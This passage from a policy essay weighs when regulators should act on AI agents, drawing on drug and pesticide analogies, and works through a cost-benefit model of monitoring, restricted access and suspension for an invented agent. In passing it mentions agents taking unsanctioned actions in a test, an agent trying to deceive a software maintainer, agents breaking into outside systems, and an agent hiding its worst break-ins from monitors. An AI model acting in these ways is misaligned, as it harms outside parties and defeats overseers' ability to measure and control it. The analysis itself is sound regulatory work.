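Developers replace models within months, which counts against waiting. In the earlier drug example, waiting for a two-year study was better than a permanent suspension because the drug would be on sale for another ten years. If it would be on sale for only one year and the study took nine months, waiting would save about four lives, while immediate suspension would save 11. The study would be more useful if its results also applied to the next product, as they partly do with AI models. But rapid replacement also means that an order against one model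 soon becomes irrelevant, which favours rules that apply to each new model.

The case for acting is usually stronger when substitutes exist, because people lose less if they can switch. Patients could take famotidine instead of ranitidine, and AI users could switch to one of the five models, out of seven, that took no unsanctioned action in AISI's July test. But an AI substitute may share the hazard, since companies use similar training methods, or it may be an open-weight model with no monitoring. A regulator needs to know which substitute users would choose before treating it as a reason to act.

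One reason to wait, at least for a short time, is that harm from misaligned AI doesn't have the long biological latency of harm from a chemical. An AI agent that carries out a million tasks a day provides as many observations, and most break-ins leave traces at once. If somebody checks the logs properly, a regulator might learn in a month what would take decades to learn about a chemical. If nobody does, the speed doesn't help. A flaw hidden in a program may also take years to do damage.

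The comparison with medicines also fails on consent. A patient takes a risky drug in the hope of benefiting from it, but the software maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive in July had never asked to use the agent. In this respect an AI agent is more like a pesticide that drifts onto a neighbour's land. That favours action, since people generally accept a higher risk for themselves than they may impose on others.

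### The break-even rate for an invented agent

Suppose an AI agent carries out a billion tasks a year. Tests and several incidents have shown that it can break into outside systems, so the hazard is certainly real and p is 1. Investigators can only narrow the rate to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000 tasks, or between 10 and 10,000 break-ins a year. The average loss per break-in, L, is $1 million.

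A regulator is considering four measures, each of which includes the milder ones:

- Incident reporting costs $500,000 a year and prevents 10% of break-ins, because developers learn from one another's cases.
- Monitoring costs $50 million and prevents 50%.
- Restricted access, which limits the agent to approved customers and websites, costs $400 million, mostly in lost usefulness, and prevents 80%.
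- Suspension costs $2 billion, or $2 for each task that people would have to do in some other way, and prevents all of them.

For monitoring, the break-even rate is

r* = 50 million / (1 × 0.5 × 1 billion × 1 million) = 0.0000001

or 1 in 10 million tasks. The table gives the break-even rates for all four measures and shows how they change with the average loss.

| Measure | Break-even rate if L is $100,000 | If L is $1 million | If L is $10 million |
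|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 2 billion |
| Monitoring | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Restricted access | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Suspension | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |

When the average loss is $1 million, only incident reporting is worthwhile across the whole range of possible rates. Monitoring comes close, since it would waste $45 million a year at the lowest rate but save almost $5 billion at the highest. Imposing it unnecessarily would therefore be a fairly small mistake, whereas an unnecessary suspension could waste nearly $2 billion a year.

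If the regulator spreads the probability evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, the average rate is about 1 in 690,000. Restricted access then saves the most on average, about $760 million a year net, compared with $670 million for monitoring. Suspension would cost about $550 million more than it saved. It is better than restricted access only if the true rate is above 1 in 125,000, which is close to the top of the range.

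This ranking depends on the assumed loss. With the same probabilities, monitoring is best on average if a break-in costs $100,000, and suspension is best if it costs $10 million. The average loss could easily be that uncertain because it depends heavily on the worst cases. If one break-in in 10,000 caused $100 billion of damage, those cases alone would add $10 million to the average. At the rates in the example, such a disaster would happen between once in a thousand years and once a year.

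Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest here, because nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster like that from ordinary break-ins. Two regulators could agree on every measured number and still disagree about suspension because only one of them takes the worst case seriously.

The figures for suspension also depend on nobody switching to a more dangerous agent. If half of the tasks moved to a rival that broke into systems twice as often, the number of break-ins would stay the same, so no rate could justify suspension.

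Monitoring also helps to measure the rate, an advantage the table leaves out. Suppose the monitors recognise half of all break-ins. If the true rate is at the top of the range, they will find about 14 a day, and the regulator can tighten the rules within the week. If they find none in three months, the rate is probably below about 1 in 42 million, too low to justify restricted access or suspension at any of the three losses in the table. Starting with monitoring therefore sacrifices little, provided the break-ins in the first few days are not disastrous and the agent doesn't hide the worst of them.
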